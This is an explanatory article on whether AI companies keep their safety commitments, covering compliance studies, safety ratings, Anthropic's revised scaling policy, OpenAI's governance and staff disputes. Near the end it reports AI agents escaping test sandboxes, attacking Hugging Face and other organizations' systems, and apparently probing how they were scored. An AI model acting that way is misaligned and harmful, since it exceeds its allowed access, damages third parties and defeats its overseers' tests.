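Political boycotts are also a poor way to enforce safety promises. In the earlier model, R counts only the damage a company suffers because it broke its word. A Democrat who deletes ChatGPT over Brockman's donation hurts OpenAI whether or not it tests its models properly, so the boycott gives OpenAI a reason to avoid donations but no additional reason to test.

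The public's general distrust of tech executives is easier to justify than its preference for some of them over others. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Such standards would be useful regardless of which executives are sincere.

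## Have AI companies kept the promises that can be checked?

Sixteen companies made the same eight promises to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, but the White House set up no way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments.

The team used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

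The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it signed only in July 2024 and had five months to publish anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better, in which case the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway.

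| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Helping to meet society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
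| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or images automatically got full marks. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way.

The lowest score is for the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17 percent and 23 percent, apparently because Palantir scores zero in the text and 100 percent in the tables. Either figure is low, but companies have a fair reason to say little about their security, since the details could help a thief.

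### What a zero means

One of the 30 indicators is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because they described making safety reviews part of the launch process and letting their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe failed because it had written about its AI ethics team but not about the team's power. Anthropic and OpenAI also failed, although Anthropic called safety work a company-wide goal.

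A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, kept it without telling anyone, or published evidence that the researchers missed, so a zero doesn't show that Anthropic's safety staff were powerless.

A zero is more damning for public reporting than for the other seven commitments. Only public reporting required companies to publish anything, so failing to publish comes close to breaking the commitment. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published no safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. Some could still argue that their models fell outside the commitments, which covered only models more powerful than existing ones.

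A pass doesn't prove good conduct, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company also did something that worked against it. Meta received a pass for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI received a pass for advancing safety research the same year it dissolved its best-known safety research team.

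### The 2023 commitments under Trump

The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such regulations, so by their own terms the commitments still apply. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the companies' promises.

After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies that had made voluntary AI commitments under Biden whether they would keep them. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the Trump administration and pointed to a post in which Altman congratulated the president-elect. Amazon, IBM and Salesforce gave general answers.

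Surprisingly, only three companies repeated their promise to a reporter, though doing so takes almost no effort. Some of the others may have worried that endorsing a Biden policy would displease the incoming president. If so, politics weakened a promise in a small way without anyone making a threat. But a company that stayed silent may still be keeping its promise.

In March 2025, a watchdog group called the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the Biden-era commitments from its website. Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

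### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, which is much easier to check. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and four more joined later.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with frameworks soon after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Several had published theirs only days before the summit. xAI published a draft and promised to finish it within three months, but took six.

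In December 2025 METR still counted 12. The missing signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some of these were no longer building anything near the frontier, so their lapse mattered less than that of Mistral and Zhipu, which were still competing to build leading models.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also put the total at 12 in March 2026. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Both companies were more than a year late by then.

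The other leading Chinese developers did not sign at Seoul, but they have made promises at home. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The companies promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterward. An updated version, which five more companies signed in July 2025, added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

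Chinese law requires companies to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before launching them, so a Chinese model may be checked even if its developer has no safety framework. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results.

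### How independent raters grade the companies

Several groups now rate AI companies on safety more generally. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the best-known ratings about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

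| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

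The ranking doesn't match how close the companies are to Trump. OpenAI is near the top and xAI near the bottom, though both have been close to him. Nine companies would be too few to establish a pattern anyway.

The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily come from the experts' preferences. The institute also campaigns to slow AI down, and some indicators reflect that. A company can gain credit for answering the institute's survey or for endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organized, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

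The most serious limit of outside ratings is that raters mostly see what companies choose to show them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The next month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the public later learned that executives had dismissed internal warnings. Outside raters will struggle to notice when a company publishes impressive tests but ignores its own staff.

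Other ratings measure narrower things. SaferAI, a nonprofit, grades companies' safety frameworks, and its highest score in mid-2025 was 35 percent, for Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence on frameworks, so the two ratings are not fully independent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, measures how much companies disclose about their models. In its 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14. Yet IBM was among the Seoul signatories that METR found had no framework, so a company can disclose a lot about its models and still fail to keep a specific promise.

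### OpenAI's 20 percent

Individual promises are sometimes easier to judge than whole companies. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the effort.

Ten months later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it anything close to 20 percent.

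In summer 2024, after US senators asked about the promise, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI told the senators that it had always meant the promise to cover more than one team.

The original announcement is hard to reconcile with that reading. In it, OpenAI promised the computing power for one research problem, controlling superintelligent AI, whereas "safety efforts" could include filtering what ChatGPT tells its users today. OpenAI published no figures with either statement, so outsiders can't check even the looser version.

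OpenAI might still technically keep its original promise. The four years end in July 2027, and the company now has so much more computing power that a fifth of what it had secured by mid-2023 would be a small part of the total. But if Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI was not keeping the promise while the team existed, when 20 percent would have been a significant sacrifice. Of the three promises tested here, this is the one most likely to have been broken.

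### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the 2023 commitments, Google promised to publish a report on each significant new model they covered, including the safety evaluations Google had carried out. At the Seoul summit, it also promised to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in assessing its models' risks.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days. It published no safety report. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the company would publish a report when the model became generally available. Google said it had already tested the model for safety.

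Google published a six-page summary on April 16, 22 days later. Critics thought it lacked detail, and Google published a much fuller technical report in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that Britain's AI Security Institute was among those that had tested its models.

Google kept this promise late. The commitments set no deadline, so it can argue that it followed their wording. But a safety report is most useful when people start using a model, and calling a release "experimental" does not make the model less dangerous to the public. If companies can use that label to delay a report, they can choose when to publish it.

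OpenAI made a similar argument that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it was not a frontier model. The argument was more reasonable in this case because OpenAI already had more capable models, but the company was again deciding for itself what the promise covered.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise was the most demanding of the three, and by its own account the company never had to choose between pausing and falling behind. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out the safeguards needed at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to make them safe. It called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government.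 In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

The company rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists safeguards that the whole industry should adopt but says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." (This was also the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military uses. No public evidence connects the two, and the rewrite did not give Hegseth what he wanted.)

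The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until the lead is gone. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it must wait until it can too. Neither rule applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to neglect safety.

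Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't establish that they were dangerous. Second, one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers. Third, government had moved slowly in what Anthropic called "an anti-regulatory political climate", so the company could not expect its rivals to face the same limits.

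The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, AI policy researchers at GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. In 2024 the company widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Few people seem to have understood the pledge that way. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for this. In a comment on the piece on the forum LessWrong, a critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow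 the company closely consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now regard all AI companies' safety commitments as worthless.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before having to act on it, so it did not break the pledge in the ordinary sense. But people who relied on the pledge, including staff who chose Anthropic because of it, can't take back what they gave in return. This is the levee problem from Kydland and Prescott, in which whoever makes a promise has less reason to keep it once others have acted on it.

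The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to stop if a model's risks would exceed the company's thresholds. That promise made no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic could avoid the contradiction by defining its thresholds relative to what other companies do, but they would then rise whenever a rival behaved badly and do little to limit risk.

Anthropic still slowed down voluntarily after dropping the pledge. On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, the company announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). According to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no specific incident prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei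 wrote that a pause in AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The delay is better evidence of caution than that statement, because Anthropic gave up training time. But it does not restore the old pledge, since outsiders cannot know what would make Amodei change his mind.

### When is a revision an escape?

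The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI, for instance, said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

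Companies reply that safety frameworks have to change as knowledge grows, and they are partly right. In 2023, people mostly used language models to chat. By 2026, the models could browse the web, write software and act on their own for long periods. A company that still ran only its 2023 tests would endanger the public even though it had kept its promises.

Williams and Freund make a stronger case for Anthropic's change in particular. The loss of the pause pledge troubled them at first, but they came to see the update more favorably. They argue that keeping the pledge would have forced Anthropic either to fall behind less careful developers or to use its exception and carry on. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment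 the company won't follow. In exchange, Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk of its models, including some models it uses only internally.

That honesty is worth something, but it only shows that Anthropic did not hide what it was doing. A borrower who announces that he won't repay a loan is being honest too. The company's reason for changing its mind matters more. A revision can serve the promise's original purpose if the company has learned something about the danger or about how well a safeguard works. If it has mainly learned that keeping the promise is expensive, it is using the revision to get out of the promise.

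By this test, Anthropic's reasons are mixed. Anthropic did discover that its thresholds were ambiguous, but that is at least as much a reason to improve the tests as to drop the pause. The difficulty of building the strongest safeguards was also partly a discovery, but a promise to pause if a safeguard can't be built is meant for exactly that situation.

The argument about rivals is the hardest to judge. Anthropic says that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This could be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument, it always supports continuing, and outsiders have no way to test it.

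Anthropic's case shows how politics can weaken a promise without any favor or threat to the company that made it. Because the Trump administration was unwilling to bind all developers, Anthropic could expect to lose more by pausing alone. Williams and Freund conclude that a company in this position should push harder for regulation, and in March 2026 they thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning required. Anthropic has since called for mandatory testing and for blocking dangerous models that lack adequate safeguards.

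The timing of a change can also reveal that a company is escaping a commitment. To its credit, Anthropic has published a log of its revisions, which makes the pattern easier to see. In 2024 it reported completing a set of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first put one of its security standards into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to withstand.

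On February 10, 2026, the company said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If they had, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

Anthropic gave a reason each time, and some of the reasons are convincing. Rushed evaluations can be worse than slightly later ones, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model even though it had concluded that the old threshold did not require one. But when a company repeatedly loosens rules just as they begin to constrain it, outsiders should expect it to loosen the next one too.

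A company could ease this suspicion by limiting its own freedom to revise its promises. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust the company set up to protect its mission. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. If it had to give six months' notice before loosening any safeguard, it could still correct its mistakes, but staff, customers and legislators would have time to object while the old promise was in force.

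## Can boards, trusts and staff hold executives to their word?

Directors can dismiss a chief executive who breaks a promise, and employees can resign or go to the press. Both groups know more than outsiders about what the company is doing. OpenAI's founders relied on a board to keep the company to its purpose, and in November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days.

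### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Altman

In 2015 OpenAI was a nonprofit, with no shareholders to demand a return. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment but remained under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and the nonprofit would keep anything beyond that. Most of the nonprofit's directors could not own a stake in the company, and in its agreement with investors the company advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

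The cap lowered G, the gain that a company in the earlier model gives up by keeping a promise, but a hundredfold return is still a great deal to give up. The board's job was to enforce the mission, and no investor could overrule it, but OpenAI came to depend heavily on one investor, Microsoft. Fortune (2023) compared the terms of Microsoft's January 2023 investment to OpenAI lending itself out until Microsoft had made its money back.

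On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, also signed it. Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner (who co-wrote the CSET paper on costly signals) and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted to dismiss him, lost their seats.

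The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run a company without staff. Many employees held shares and were about to sell some at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so they had financial as well as personal reasons to want him back. The directors also weakened their own position by refusing to explain themselves. Staff had to choose between a popular leader and a vague accusation, and some might have chosen differently if they had seen the evidence. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

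### What the directors had seen

In April 2026 The New Yorker published some of the directors' evidence in a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that they interviewed Altman and more than 100 other people, and obtained internal memos and over 200 pages of documents. Sutskever had compiled some of this material, and Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic, had compiled more. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

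Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the reporters found many small incidents, some trivial, rather than a single decisive one. Colleagues recalled that Altman had apparently claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he was probably joking.

Altman also faced serious allegations that he had misled directors and executives about the safety testing a product required and had concealed some of his financial interests. Critics also described a plan OpenAI's leaders had considered to make China, Russia and the United States bid against each other for advanced AI. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had looked at for a time.

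The allegation about testing matters most for safety promises. Directors rarely test models themselves, so they depend on executives to tell them what the company has done. If what executives say is false, the board can't enforce much.

Farrow said most of the people interviewed felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. But journalists don't interview a random sample, and Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI. It counts in their favor that both wrote their complaints while they still worked at OpenAI.

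According to Farrow, Altman acknowledged past problems of this kind, attributed them to being a people pleaser, and said he had changed. Farrow doubted that Altman was as Machiavellian as his harshest critics believe. Even the kinder explanation is a problem for anyone relying on Altman's promises, because a leader who tells each audience what it wants to hear will promise caution to people who want caution. Marantz pointed to the Pentagon dispute, in which Altman publicly backed Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract. But OpenAI also asked the government not to blacklist Anthropic, so his support wasn't only for show.

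### The restructuring of 2025

After Altman's return, OpenAI's leaders planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees wrote an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, to block the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

That October the company became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general let the change go ahead on several conditions:

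- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can order precautions or halt a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

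These commitments are harder to drop than a policy on OpenAI's website because the company made them to officials who can take it to court. The committee's power to halt a release is also far more specific than most safety promises. But most of the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves.

A model can also do harm before its release. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The committee could have ordered stricter precautions for testing, but only if someone had told it they were needed.

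### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its founding purpose in court. In August 2024 he accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated money for its stated purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to charity and the for-profit structure undone (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

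OpenAI's main defense was that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued Musk knew this and sued because he couldn't have sole control of the company. Musk's lawyers produced a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. That suggests Brockman saw a moral problem, but it doesn't establish a legal promise. Brockman also revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Fortune reported that twelve former employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk, accusing OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them.

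The court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, as Musk alleged. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", but the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

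The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke its founding promise, or whether it made one that a court would enforce. But the case does illustrate how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company abandons in stages. OpenAI argued that Musk should have sued soon after it set up the for-profit in 2019, while Musk argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. A donor may have too little to complain about after the first small change, but may be too late to sue by the time the breach is obvious.

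### Who could remove the other leaders?

| Company | Who can dismiss its leader | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the nonprofit appoints | The two boards overlap, and staff forced Altman's return in 2023 |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which an independent trust elects | The founders elect three of seven directors, and staff may decide a fourth |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the board |
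| SpaceX, which owns xAI | The board | Musk controls most of the votes |

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. Its members, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The seven founders elect the other three. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that the founders hold 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote through an entity that owns a single special share.

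On paper, the trust could replace a majority of the board, and the new directors could dismiss Amodei. But the trust does not fully control one of its four seats. If it tries to fill that seat, or to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Whoever holds the seat could join the founders' three directors to form a majority. Employees might therefore decide a fight between the trust and the founders. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly backed their chief executive in 2023. The rule could also protect Anthropic from trustees who act rashly.

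No such fight has become public. The board must consult the trust about changes to the safety framework, so the trustees presumably knew in advance that the company was dropping its pledge to pause. Outsiders don't know whether the trustees agreed or objected.

Zuckerberg has much simpler protection. He owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him around 61 percent of the vote. In 2019 most of Meta's outside shareholders supported a proposal for an independent chair, but it failed.

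Musk has similar control of SpaceX. His AI company, xAI, began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. Musk also sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission.

A founder whose job is safe can turn down profits that investors want. Amodei could delay training Anthropic's next model without worrying that shareholders would vote him out. But the same protection would let a reckless founder ignore everyone else. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders had not wanted any one person to control AI that surpassed humans, "no matter how good their intents are".

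### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave the public very little say over the company. It has five classes of common stock and sells only one to the public, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But shareholders can sue if Anthropic misleads them, so a false statement about safety could now be expensive.

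Investors who can't outvote the founders can also make caution costly by selling their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that some investors might value the stock less because the company has to balance their interests against a public benefit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burned billions of dollars. A company in that position may need to issue more shares, and it raises less money if the price has fallen.

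A stock market listing also lets more people enforce the company's stated purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its public purpose with profits, but they normally need to own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would cost $40 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless the decision is plainly unreasonable.

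### Staff as a check

AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, so a threat to resign can worry a chief executive more than a director's objection. A mass threat worked at OpenAI in 2023, but staff used it to bring back the chief executive the board had fired. Individual resignations over safety have achieved less. Each one removes someone who might have objected to later decisions, and Amodei's departure gave OpenAI another rival.

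OpenAI has also repeatedly broken up its safety teams. It broke up its Superalignment team, then lost its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to the technology site TNW. That August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

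Staff can also speak out, but until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares, although Vox found the provision in company documents he had signed.

OpenAI then released former employees from these terms. Jacob Hilton, who had worked there, credited the company for the change but said staff might still fear being fired and sued, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. When current and former staff asked for stronger protection that June, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

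Politics may also affect what staff can publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Even when staff do speak up, executives can ignore them, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the Hugging Face attack.

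Several people who raised concerns at OpenAI have lost their jobs, and the company and the employees usually disagree about why. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO.

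In October 2026 three more members of OpenAI's safety staff said the company had fired them. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports these accounts.

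Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company would use the firings to justify limiting outside auditors' access. They also denied leaking to the press concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its newest model. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

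OpenAI may be right. A company has to control who handles its secrets, and people who have lost their jobs have reason to prefer the most flattering explanation. But OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't judge. Its remaining employees now have to guess how frankly they can talk to an auditor, and guarded answers make an auditor less likely to find a broken promise.

The following month, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some thought training should stop altogether. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources were anonymous, so we can't tell how common these views are.

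OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed some training to improve security.

Many employees have money at stake too, because they own shares that could lose value if their company holds back a product. If Anthropic's trust ever tries to replace a director over safety, the employees voting on it may have to choose between acting on their fears about the models and protecting their savings.

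## What do the White House accord and slowdown calls of 2026 commit anyone to?

In September 2026, an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause in AI development, and fears like those of the companies' staff became national news. By the end of the month, Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown, Trump had dismissed the idea of new rules, and six companies had signed a safety accord with him.

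### From Hugging Face to the White House

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 supposedly isolated AI agents took part, apparently mostly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident.

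On August 4 the White House met the leading developers to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept its rules private.

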